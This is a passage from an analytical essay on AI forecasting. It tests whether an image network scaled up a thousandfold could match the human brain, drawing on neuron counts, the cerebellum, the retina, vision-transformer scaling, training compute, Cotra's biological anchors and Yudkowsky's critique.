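| Occipital cortex, at the back | 39,000 | 1.7 |
| V1 | 58,000 | 1.3 |

V1 has more than three times as many neurons per milligram as the prefrontal cortex. The number of neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface varies even more, from about 20,000 at the front of the brain to more than 90,000 in V1. Older models were based on the assumption that this number was constant.

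Ribeiro and colleagues found that one formula related the volume of grey matter to its number of neurons everywhere in the cortex, including the prefrontal cortex, except in the occipital cortex. The occipital cortex, which handles most visual processing, followed a different formula, with more neurons in the same volume. Almost any other region would therefore be a better example of typical cortex to scale up from. The study covers a single brain, but *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* describes an earlier survey of four primate species in which V1 again had the highest density.

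The neurons in every layer of V1 are also smaller on average than those in other cortical areas, according to *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, a study of chimpanzees. Small neurons tend to have fewer synaptic inputs, and neuroscientists think they are less likely to transform the incoming signal dramatically. If that is right, neurons elsewhere in the cortex need more computing than V1's, and q is above 1 for those regions. If computing depends on the amount of tissue rather than the number of cells, the densities suggest that a prefrontal neuron needs roughly three times as much computing as a neuron in V1.

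The layers also vary, even between neighbouring areas. *Distribution of GABAergic Neurons and VGluT1 and VGAT Immunoreactive Boutons* reports that in ferrets, layer 4, which receives much of the input from the relay stations, holds 28% of the neurons in the primary visual area but about 19% in the two areas next to it. Long-distance wiring differs too. Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that, within the human hemisphere, the prefrontal cortex sends the largest fraction of its connections through the white matter, along the thinnest fibres. FLOP/s figures don't include the work of moving signals around, so a prefrontal region could be harder for a computer to match than its FLOP/s figure suggests.

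Mountcastle could still be right, since one basic circuit could come in several sizes. A threefold difference in density is also small compared with the other uncertainties in the calculation, though the differences outside the cortex are larger.

### Innate circuits and the goals of learning

The hippocampus, a curled structure on the inner edge of the temporal lobe, has a simpler layered arrangement than most of the cortex. People who lose it on both sides can still see, talk and reason, but form almost no new memories of events. The basal ganglia, deep in the brain, help select actions and learn from reward, and most of their neurons inhibit other neurons. The brainstem controls breathing and many reflexes. An image network has no obvious counterpart to any of these functions.

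Marblestone and several other researchers think some of these older structures steer what the cortex learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed the idea at length. The cortex starts out knowing little and learns from experience. Genes largely specify the circuits in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger and body temperature, and these circuits determine which outcomes count as good or bad. A baby doesn't have to learn that pain is unpleasant or that sugar tastes good. A crude inborn detector for face-like patterns could also turn a newborn's eyes towards people, so that the cortex receives many examples of faces and learns to tell them apart.

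Consistent with this division, rats that have lost their cerebral cortex can still walk, eat and groom themselves, so the circuits for basic behaviour must lie elsewhere. It is much less clear how a fixed circuit could supply a goal such as being liked by one's friends, which depends on concepts the cortex has to learn. The boundary may also be less sharp than the theory implies, since genes influence the layout of the cortex too.

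These circuits hardly affect the budget claim, but they may matter much more to the other one. The brain has 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, which leaves about a billion for everything else. Even if each of those needed ten times as much computing as a neuron in V1, they would add only about a tenth to an estimate for the whole brain. But if Marblestone and Byrnes are right, a cortex without these circuits would have no reason to look for food, avoid danger or seek company, even if it were a thousand times larger.

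### The cerebellum and the count of V1

The cerebellum is a much bigger problem for the calculation. Scaling from V1 to the whole brain by neuron count gave a factor of 307, and the cerebellum accounts for 246 of that. Counting only the cerebral cortex reduces the factor to 57 and the estimate based on CoAtNet-7 and V1 from 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s to 1.5 × 10^15.

Whether to count the cerebellum's neurons equally depends on what they do, and they are unlike the neurons of the visual cortex. Fiez and Stoodley list several differences between the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum's surface has three layers instead of six. Its output comes from Purkinje cells, which exist nowhere else in the brain and inhibit their targets, whereas the main output of the cerebral cortex is excitatory. The cerebral cortex has orderly maps of the body, but the cerebellum has several complete maps with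 no clear ranking, and neighbouring patches can represent distant body parts. Fiez and Stoodley warn that assumptions based on the cerebral cortex may not hold for the cerebellum.

Most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, and Carlsmith cites a figure of about 50 billion of them. Each receives only four or five inputs, compared with thousands for a typical neuron in the cerebral cortex. The roughly 15 million Purkinje cells receive up to about 100,000 inputs each. This gives about 0.25 trillion synapses for the granule cells and 1.5 trillion for the Purkinje cells, which together are under 2% of even the lowest commonly used estimate for the whole brain, 100 trillion. The total leaves out the cerebellum's less numerous cell types, but they are unlikely to change it much.

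The cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons, about 10% of its mass, less than 10% of its energy use and perhaps 2% of its synapses. If computation is proportional to mass, the cerebellum adds an eighth to the computation of the cerebral cortex, and the scaling factor from V1 rises from 57 to about 64. Counting every neuron equally gives a factor nearly five times as large. Carlsmith's own mechanistic estimate depends mainly on activity at synapses, so it would also imply that the cerebellum needs little computation.

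The cerebellum could still be doing more than those numbers indicate. Its newer, outer parts connect to regions of the cerebral cortex involved in language and thought, and tend to become active at the same time as those regions. Fiez and Stoodley think the cerebellum learns internal models, some that predict the result of a movement and others that compute the commands for a desired movement. They suggest it may do something similar for language, such as predicting the next words in a noisy bar. No machine has matched the cerebellum at this work, so there is no FLOP/s figure to compare with the neuron count.

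The neuron count used for V1 affects the result as much as the cerebellum does. Carlsmith suspects that the 1995 figure of 280 million is too low because of two studies of chimpanzees, whose brains are much smaller than ours. One found 675 million neurons in V1. The other found 737 million in one half of V1, or about 1.4 billion in total. If human V1 is larger than chimpanzee V1 by the same proportion as the rest of the cortex, it could have close to 3 billion.

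Human measurements point to a lower number. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* uses an area of 1,470 square millimetres for human V1, a depth of 2.5 millimetres and a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which gives about 550 million neurons, or 1.1 billion if the area covers only one hemisphere. But the density comes from chimpanzees, macaques, marmosets and mice. Ribeiro and colleagues measured 58,000 neurons per milligram in a human V1, and a cubic millimetre of brain weighs about a milligram. At that density, the same volume holds about 210 million neurons, or 430 million if it has to be doubled.

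| Neurons in V1 | Basis | Factor for the whole brain | Factor for the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | Human density, area of both halves | 410 | 76 |
| 280 million | 1995 estimate | 307 | 57 |
| 430 million | Human density, area of one half | 200 | 37 |
| 550 million | Density from other species, area of both halves | 156 | 29 |
| 1.1 billion | Density from other species, area of one half | 78 | 15 |
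| 3 billion | Carlsmith's upper figure | 29 | 5 |

The old estimate lies between the two figures that use a human density, so it looks better than Carlsmith feared. But one elderly woman's brain is weak evidence, and neuron counts vary between people. Her hemisphere had 4.6 billion neurons, compared with an average of 6.2 billion in hemispheres the same laboratory had counted before. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall to tissue that stuck to the blade.

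Their count also helps estimate the size of the whole visual cortex, for which Carlsmith used a range of 1 to 10 billion neurons. The slices they classed as occipital contained a third of the cerebral cortex's 16 billion neurons, or about 5.3 billion, which is 6% of the neurons in the brain. This is a rough stand-in for the visual cortex, since the slices include some tissue that isn't visual and leave out visual areas further forward. The factor of 1,000 comes from a round figure of a tenth of the brain's neurons. That would be 8.6 billion, more than half of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, and Carlsmith thought that looked too high.

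### People born without a cerebellum

A few people are born with almost no cerebellum. If they could do everything that other people do, one could drop the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons from the calculation and use the factor for the cerebral cortex. Stories of such people leading entirely normal lives have circulated since at least 1940.

Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, review the published cases, which differ widely:

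- A 22-year-old man had trouble coordinating his movements, but his mental development was typical.
- A 24-year-old woman with no cerebellum at all had mild to moderate problems with movement and slurred speech.
- One person had no movement problems and only learning difficulties.
- A 59-year-old had difficulty controlling eye movements, speech and walking, and had developed slowly and struggled to learn.
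- Two children had delayed speech, obsessive rituals and trouble understanding social cues, along with poor working memory and spatial skills.

Others with mild intellectual disability could read or ride a bicycle. In many cases small pieces of the cerebellum remained, and other parts of the movement system may have made up for part of the loss.

Fiez and Stoodley call the idea that a person can be perfectly fine without a cerebellum a "neuromyth". They write that all the well-studied cases showed signs of both movement and cognitive problems, such as late walking, delayed language or poor results at school. They add that people with a deficit can still score normally on clinical tests, because most of these tests were designed with the cerebral cortex in mind. A person might speak correctly but more slowly, or take longer to learn something new.

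It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the missing cerebellum, because the condition often comes with malformations elsewhere. The girl Costanzo and colleagues followed from age 5 to 15 also had an abnormally folded cortex and two rare gene variants. She walked at three and had mild intellectual impairment, and her abilities declined in adolescence. Many babies with the condition die early, so the adults in the literature are likely to be the milder cases.

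Even so, people with a fifth of the usual number of neurons can read and hold a conversation, which would be very surprising if each granule cell did as much as a neuron in the cerebral cortex. This supports giving the cerebellum a low weight, but not a weight of zero. Carlsmith wants a budget that covers everything the brain can do, and he thinks some tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, depend crucially on the cerebellum. Someone who only wants a machine that can write essays might reasonably leave the cerebellum out.

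### The retina and the circuits that are easy to model

Estimates that start from the retina have to assume more uniformity across the brain, because the retina isn't part of the cortex. Carlsmith lists several ways the retina may be unusual. It performs one specialised set of tasks, and it has to fit inside the eye and let light through to the cells at the back. Its neurons have fewer connections than cortical neurons, and signals run mostly in one direction. It probably also changes less with experience.

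Some of these differences might make other tissue take more computing to match, and Carlsmith finds the last one especially striking. Marblestone expects that modeling how synapses learn, under common theories, would take within a factor of 10 to 100 of one FLOP per spike at each synapse. If the retina hardly learns and the rest of the brain learns all the time, an estimate scaled up from the retina could be too low by a factor in that range.

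A simulation of a single cortical neuron suggests an even larger gap. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one large cortical cell. Carlsmith estimates that the network uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, about as much as the salamander network uses to predict 2,500 retinal ganglion cells. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer could reproduce its output. Carlsmith gives this evidence little weight, as he does the networks that predict retinal cells. He points out that predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does.

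There are also reasons to think the retina is no simpler than other neural tissue. Moravec argued that because vision is so important, evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average neural tissue. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it is not particularly simple compared with other circuits. It probably has about a hundred types of cell. Several retina experts were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

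Scientists may have succeeded in modelling the retina and a few similar circuits because those circuits are simple. Carlsmith describes two other examples. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce rhythms that control its muscles, and fairly simple neuron models reproduce those rhythms well. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions appears to carry out a few mathematical operations, such as multiplication, which a program could perform directly. If researchers have tried many circuits and published their successes with the simple ones, those successes are a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

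Marblestone replies that the successes mostly reflect how accessible those circuits are to researchers, who can shine a known pattern of light on a retina and record what leaves it. Deep in the cortex, they often don't know what a circuit's inputs mean or what its output is for. On this view, the frontal lobe could be as simple, neuron for neuron, as the retina and still be much harder to study. But Marblestone also says that deeper circuits have more complex architecture and need different kinds of theory, which concedes part of the objection. The circuit that controls the crab's stomach is another reason for caution. Eve Marder, an expert on it, told Carlsmith that its biological machinery helps it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models of it can't do.

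The thousandfold argument has a selection problem, because people choose the visual cortex as the reference region when machines already do well at one of its tasks. If engineers tend to solve the tasks that need the least compute first, matching the remaining regions will take more compute per neuron than matching the visual cortex. The history of AI gives only mixed support for this, since computers beat people at chess long before they could reliably recognise a cat. Carlsmith doubts that the amount of brain activity people use to play noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go has any simple relation to the FLOP/s a machine needs to match them. Evolution had far longer to improve our vision than our ability to play board games, so for tasks like these the brain may use a great deal of tissue to do what a computer does with little compute. Some regions could therefore have a q well below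 1.

### What q could be

When an estimate starts from V1 and scales by number of neurons, the plausible range of q depends mostly on how much computing the rest of the cortex needs per neuron and how much computing the cerebellum does. The table gives q for several combinations and shows how each changes a scale factor of 1,000. Where the calculation assigns no computing to the cerebellum, it also leaves out the remaining billion neurons.

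| Computing per neuron in the rest of the cortex, compared with V1 | Computing per neuron in the cerebellum, compared with V1 | q | A factor of 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | None | 0.19 | 190 |
| 3 times as much | None | 0.56 | 560 |
| The same | The same | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 times as much | The same | 1.4 | 1,400 |
| 10 times as much | The same | 2.7 | 2,700 |

The threefold figure comes from the measured densities. The tenfold figure is a guess that allows for larger neurons with more inputs. The second row seems closest to the evidence, because the cerebellum's synapses, energy use and mass all suggest that its neurons do much less than V1's, as does the fact that some people manage without a cerebellum. Adding a little for the cerebellum would put q between 0.5 and 1.

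The value of q could be larger, but it would reach 10 only if neurons in the rest of the cortex needed about 50 times as much computing as neurons in V1. Nothing in the anatomy suggests a difference that large, though nobody has measured the computing directly. For the retina the range is much wider, from somewhat below 1 if Moravec was right about how dense its computing is, to 100 or more if learning takes a lot of computing.

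With V1 as the starting point, the uniformity assumption adds less uncertainty to the budget calculation than some of the other guesses. Going from the bottom row of the table to the top changes the result by a factor of 14, so the CoAtNet-7 estimate of 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s could fall to 1.5 × 10^15 or rise to about 2 × 10^16. Guesses about how much of the visual cortex's work goes into classification changed the result by a factor of 33, and replacing one classifier with another changed it by a factor of 2,600.

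## What a larger network also needs: architecture, training data and objective

Even if the scale factor is right, it gives only an amount of computing. The fourth premise is that an image network enlarged to use that much computing would do what the brain does. Image networks have grown more than a hundredfold since 2012, so there is some evidence about how growth affects them.

### What scaling laws predict

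Researchers often train networks of one design at many sizes and plot how many mistakes each one makes. The points usually fall close to a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the error on the training objective, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, for instance because some labels are wrong. Researchers choose A, B, a and b to fit their results, and the exponents tend to be small. If a is 0.1, a network a thousand times larger only halves the second term, since 1000^0.1 is about 2. The third term stays the same unless D also grows.

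*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) measured how error depends on data and compute for the vision transformer, a design that cuts a picture into patches and calculates how much information each patch should take from the others. The largest version had 2 billion parameters and classified 90.45% of ImageNet pictures correctly, a record at the time. It still got 84.86% right after learning from only ten ImageNet pictures per category.

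A scaling law predicts only the kind of error that the researchers measured. If L is the error in naming objects, the curve predicts how well a network a thousand times larger would name objects. The claim that such a network would match the brain needs a separate argument that the brain's other abilities would appear as naming improves.

### Image networks that have already grown

AlexNet, which beat all earlier programs on ImageNet in 2012, had about 60 million parameters. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues at Google built ViT-22B, which has about 370 times as many (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, 2023). The largest version of DINOv3 has about 7 billion, or 115 times as many as AlexNet. These comparisons don't isolate size, because the design and training changed too. But both larger networks learned from pictures without any text, much as the enlarged network in the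 argument would.

ViT-22B learned to label about 4 billion pictures using a list of 30,000 categories. Djolonga and colleagues then kept its parameters fixed and fitted only a simple final layer to ImageNet. They compared it with smaller vision transformers that they tested the same way:

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet error | ObjectNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 15.8% | 44.0% |
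| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| ViT-G/14 | 1.8 billion | 11.0% | 30.5% |
| ViT-e/14 | 3.9 billion | 10.7% | 28.5% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 10.5% | 25.7% |

The ImageNet error has almost stopped falling. The last step multiplied the parameters by 5.5 and lowered the error by a quarter of a percentage point. On ObjectNet, the everyday photographs without the usual cues, larger networks still make fewer errors. From the top row to the bottom, the parameters increase about 250-fold and the error falls by two-fifths. If that trend continued, a network a thousand times larger than ViT-22B would still get about 13% of the pictures wrong, or 17% at the slower rate of the last step. Both figures are rough because the networks may also differ in how much training they had.

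A change in the training data brought the ObjectNet error about as low as the trend predicts for a thousandfold enlargement. Djolonga and colleagues trained a second network, for text, to match captions with ViT-22B's output for the corresponding pictures. This text network had perhaps a billion parameters. Together, the two networks could choose the category name that best fitted a photograph, with an error of 12.4% on ObjectNet. The comparison isn't exact, because the pictures were somewhat larger in this test and the method of answering was different.

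ViT-22B also relied more on shape than earlier networks did. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, 87% of its answers that matched either one matched the shape, a higher share than for any earlier network. It was also better than smaller networks at learning to divide a scene into labelled regions from few examples. With 1,200 training pictures, it scored 44.7 out of 100, 2.3 points more than ViT-G, but with more pictures the two scored about the same.

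Scaling up ViT-22B and DINOv3 took more than adding parameters. At around 8 billion parameters, standard vision transformer training broke down after a few thousand steps because each patch began to draw information almost entirely from one other patch. The researchers had to change the design to prevent this.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a different problem in *DINOv3*, a paper named after their network. One copy of the network, the student, learns to match the output of another, the teacher, when the two see different views of the same picture. In networks with more than 300 million parameters, long training with this method made the descriptions of individual image patches worse. The researchers therefore added a term to the objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the teacher. The larger size helped only after this change,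 when the network beat specialised systems at locating objects and dividing scenes into regions, even with its parameters fixed.

Making these networks larger did not and could not enable them to hold a conversation, plan a journey or pick up a cup, because ViT-22B outputs scores for labels and DINOv3 outputs lists of numbers that describe a picture. Engineers can connect such a network to a language model or a robot, where its descriptions are often useful. But the language in the ViT-22B experiment came from captions and a separate text network, and Siméoni and colleagues aligned DINOv3 with text only after its main training.

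Size may not be the main limit on these networks' vision. Siméoni and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 to train smaller versions, and one with about 300 million parameters came close to it on a variety of tasks. So a network with about a twentieth of the parameters could hold much of what the large one had learned, though it might not have learned this without the large one.

### What the objective rewards

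Training rewards an image-labelling network only for getting the labels right. If two photographs show the same cup, one with the handle on the left and the other with it on the right, both have the label "cup", so telling them apart doesn't improve the network's score. Training may even push the network to treat them alike. But a person reaching for the cup has to take account of where the handle is.

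Networks trained to label pictures do pick up some abilities they weren't trained for. ViT-22B was trained only on labels for whole pictures, but its output contains enough information about where things are for a simple added layer to divide a scene into regions. Information about where an object ends presumably helps a network to name it. Such side effects are less likely for abilities that have less to do with naming, such as deciding whether to apologise to an old colleague, which has no bearing on any label.

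Enlarging the network doesn't change what counts as an error. As an image-labelling network approaches the lowest possible error, E in the scaling law, further training has less error left to correct. A thousandfold increase in size could bring the network closer to that limit, but its training still wouldn't reward planning.

A defender could reply that the objective is easy to change. Text covers nearly everything people talk about, so a network that predicts the next word can reduce its error by learning facts, arithmetic and what people tend to want. A network that predicts video can reduce its error by learning something about how objects move. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no large network could match the brain. But it gives up the premise that enlarging an image network would be enough, because the new network's abilities would come from what it was learning to predict,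 and the comparison with the visual cortex would be used only to set the compute budget.

### A picture collection and a child's experience

The essay on the parameter efficiency of vision models compares Stable Diffusion's training data, about 2 billion pictures, with what a person sees. At ten images a second for 18 hours a day, a person sees about 237 million images a year and reaches 2 billion in under nine years. At the same rate, a person would take about seven years to see as many pictures as DINOv3 was trained on (1.7 billion) and about 17 years to see as many as ViT-22B was (4 billion).

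A child therefore sees different images from these networks, but not vastly more of them. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision networks on ultrasound scans, describes DINOv3's collection as a selection from public Instagram posts. People choose what to post, so the collection has a great variety of separate scenes. A child sees the same kitchen thousands of times, from slightly different positions. The essay points out that this makes a person's images much more redundant. They are therefore worse for learning many categories, but probably better for learning how things look as one walks past them.

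Researchers have tested whether ordinary experience is enough to learn to recognise objects. They trained vision transformers with up to 633 million parameters on as much as 5,000 hours of long, continuous video, most of it filmed from a person's own viewpoint. Accuracy improved fastest when they increased the network's size, the amount of video and its sharpness together. They estimated that a network with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 hours (about 2.3 years) of sharper video, would roughly match people on ImageNet.

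That estimate extrapolates to about four times as many parameters, hours and pixels as the researchers had tried, so it could be wrong. If it is right, a general-purpose network can learn one human ability from a human amount of experience. That is encouraging for the argument, although the ability is again naming objects.

Children also get information that no collection of pictures contains. A parent points at a cup and says "cup". The child drops it, hears it break and sees the parent's face. The child sees, hears and feels what happens as a result of an action, all at once, and can repeat the action to see whether the same thing happens. Photographs can show a cup on a table and pieces of a cup on the floor, but not what caused it to break. A thousand times as many photographs would show more broken cups, but not what the network could have done to prevent the damage.

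### Memory, feedback and action

An image classifier keeps no information from one picture to the next, so it can't tell whether a ball that has just rolled behind a sofa is still there. A larger classifier of the same design would have the same problem. Networks that take in many video frames at once can compare earlier frames with later ones, but only within the clip they receive.

A classifier also performs a fixed number of steps, because the signal passes through its layers once, however hard the picture is. Enlarging a network need not add steps. ViT-22B has 48 layers, fewer than the 56 of the much smaller ViT-e, because its designers made the layers wider instead. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) notes that DINOv3's largest version has the same 40 layers as its 1.1-billion-parameter predecessor.

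Forty or fifty steps may be plenty for a quick look. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique of forecasts based on the brain, cites a rule of thumb among neuroscientists that the brain performs at most about 100 steps in a row when it perceives something. But a person can look again, or think about the scene for an hour, with each thought leading to the next. To do this, a network needs some way to feed its results back into itself, which wider layers don't provide.

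Acting also requires a feedback loop through the outside world. When a robot turns its camera, it changes the next image it receives. To learn which turns are useful, it needs an output that controls the camera and a training signal that depends on what it then sees, and an image-labelling network has neither.

Finally, a classifier's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, whereas a person can recognise a new colleague the day after meeting her. Engineers can keep training the classifier, but training on new pictures alone often makes it less accurate on what it learned earlier, so they usually have to mix in old ones. A larger network may lose less of that accuracy, but it still needs a procedure for choosing what to learn and when.

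### Can size make up for design?

An opposing view is that these differences matter less than they seem to, because general designs tend to overtake specialised ones once there is enough data. The history of image networks partly supports this. The design of a convolutional network builds in the useful fact that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture. A vision transformer has less of this knowledge built in, so it must learn more from examples. The original vision transformer did very well when trained on Google's private collection of hundreds of millions of labelled pictures, and Siméoni and colleagues recount that matching it without that collection took substantial effort.

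If this view is right, a better design mainly reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained several image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 44 times less training computation than AlexNet. An old design with 44 times the compute would then match the new one, at least on this task.

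Yudkowsky doubts that this exchange rate holds for other tasks and longer periods. He argues that if better design only multiplied the effect of computing power, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have reached a professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that reached that level a decade later. He finds that implausible. Alexander accepts a milder version of the point, since later research found that the savings from better methods vary about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

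The opposing view is strongest when the two designs receive the same information and produce the same kind of answer. A transformer and a convolutional network can both label a photograph, so enough data may close the gap between them. But no amount of data can let a network remember a picture it has no means of storing, or learn from an action it cannot take. A defender could build a general network that has memory and can act, then rely on size for everything else, and this might work. Lin is sceptical even of this in *Biological Anchors external review*. She gives reasons to doubt that the designs of 2022 would scale to general intelligence, and adds that nobody knows how to define a set of designs that is small enough to search and sure to include one that would scale that far.

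### The cost of training

The formula for the scale factor covers only running the network. Training usually takes about three times as much computation per picture as running, because the procedure also has to work backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. If c is the computation to run the network on one picture and D is the number of pictures it sees in training, repeats included, the total is roughly

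training compute = 3 × c × D

Making the network a thousand times larger multiplies c by about 1,000. The effect on D depends on how much more data the larger network needs. A common assumption, familiar from language models, is that data should grow in proportion to parameters. D then also rises a thousandfold and the total rises a millionfold, so CoAtNet-7's 2 × 10^23 FLOP becomes 2 × 10^29. Other assumptions give very different totals:

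| Growth in data for a network 1,000 times larger | Increase in training compute | Total, starting from CoAtNet-7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Square root of the growth in parameters, about 32 times | 32,000 times | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Same as parameters, 1,000 times | 1 million times | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Gokce and Schrimpf's estimate, 10 million times | 10 billion times | 2 × 10^33 FLOP |

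Gokce and Schrimpf's estimate concerns similarity to the brain, which extra parameters did little to improve, so it may exaggerate the data needed for good performance. But data has grown about ten times as much as parameters in actual image networks, which gives no reason to think that assuming proportional growth is too pessimistic. Compared with AlexNet, which learned from about 1.2 million pictures, ViT-22B had 370 times as many parameters and learned from about 3,300 times as many pictures. DINOv3 had 115 times as many parameters and learned from 1,400 times as many pictures. Engineers may have used all the good pictures they could get, whether or not the networks needed them.

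Starting from ViT-22B gives a similar total. The model was trained on about 4 billion pictures, each used about three times, for a total of about 11.5 billion viewings. It divides each picture into 256 patches, so at the usual six operations per parameter for each patch, training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A model a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times more data, would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. It would also need about 4 trillion different pictures, which would take a person nearly 13,000 years to view at ten a second without a break.

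People learn with far less computation. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the training of CoAtNet-7 and 200,000 times less than 2 × 10^29. Although the brain also benefits from evolution and learns from more than pictures, the comparison suggests that proportional growth reflects how engineers train networks today and isn't something every system with the brain's abilities would need. We can also conclude little about a system's abilities from the amount of computation alone, since training CoAtNet-7 took a fifth as much as the brain performs in those 32 years and taught it only to name what is in a picture.

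According to Alexander, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, so 2 × 10^29 FLOP is two million times as much. He also reports that the computation available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a two-million-fold increase would take a little over 11 years from 2020. If the trend lasts, the amount of computation needed is not an absolute barrier, but someone would have to use it to train a network that labels pictures.

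### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to include training in a comparison with the brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when anyone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six estimates of how much computation the training would take. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists some of them, including all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, and the computation that a human brain performs by age 32.

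Cotra gave the most weight to three estimates that combine the brain's computing power with scaling laws. She assumed that the system would use about 10^16 FLOP for every second of human-speed thought, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the shortcomings of the designs of 2020. It would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses. Her formula for training is

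training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the 10^16 FLOP per second of thought, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows as a power of P. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of thought pass before the system gets feedback on how well it did.

The thousandfold argument does not include the horizon, H. An image labeller's output can be scored after a single image, so H is tiny. Someone learning to run a research project may have to wait a year, or about 30 million seconds, for the result. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates run from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones. Dividing the lower figure by F gives 10^15 seconds, or about 30 million years of experience.

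Cotra warned against using image networks as the model for transformative AI. In most designs, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per pass through the network. She notes that networks with higher ratios usually process only images and are probably less representative of transformative AI than language models are. CoAtNet-7, an image network, performs about 1,000 operations per parameter. If it grew at that ratio until it used 10^16 FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second, it would have about a trillion parameters, 1/300 of the number Cotra assumed.

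Her estimates still require a design that works at that size. She mostly assumed that researchers could enlarge existing kinds of networks, and treated better designs as a steady reduction in the computation needed. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander, reports her overall result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

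In his critique, written as a dialogue with invented versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. Moravec's work on the retina may give a reasonable estimate of the brain's computing power, but in Yudkowsky's view it doesn't show how much computing engineers will need, because the amount falls as they learn more.

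Yudkowsky's best-known example is electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks a computer will become intelligent when it draws 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky says they also use computation in very different ways, and that people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know less about it.

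The analogy between computation and watts probably goes too far. Engineers have found that networks trained with more computation do better on the same objective, and there is no similar law for watts. We can therefore infer something from the amount of computation about networks of a known kind, but much less about a brain, whose learning method nobody can write down. It is also a poor guide to whether the method for training an image labeller would produce anything else.

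Yudkowsky doesn't deny the budget claim, and is confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a human one with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons can perform only a few hundred steps a second in sequence, so the brain has to spread its work over billions of them, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. Some calculations that take a vast number of neurons should therefore need little computation on a chip. But he objects to the inference that anyone with that much computing could build the mind. He imagines Moravec replying that evolution found the brain without foresight, so engineers with the same computing power should manage it too. Yudkowsky answers that if this were so, supercomputers should already have been matching spiders at seeing and moving.

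Against Cotra, he argued that researchers would look for methods that need less computation rather than wait decades to train a network with 300 trillion parameters, so her estimates were more likely to be too high than too low. A defender of Cotra can accept this and treat her figures as an upper limit, since a more efficient method would only bring the date forward. The same defence doesn't work for the fourth premise of the thousandfold argument, which is still false if the more efficient method is something other than an enlarged image network.

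### How the forecasts turned out

Cotra's forecast now looks too slow, and the reason for the error matters for any argument that starts from image networks. Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of Cotra's model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their largest mistake was expecting better methods to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%.

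Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's measurements of how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet. Alexander says that this task was too easy. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reduce the compute needed to label pictures at AlexNet's level, while methods for the most advanced systems still had much room to improve. The trend from image classifiers misled Cotra, a careful forecaster, even though she had noted that she spent little time on that part of her forecast.

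With the corrected figures, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI around 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* reran the model with data from Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing, and predicted full automation of the economy, also around 2030. Both results depend on Epoch's data, so neither independently confirms the other.

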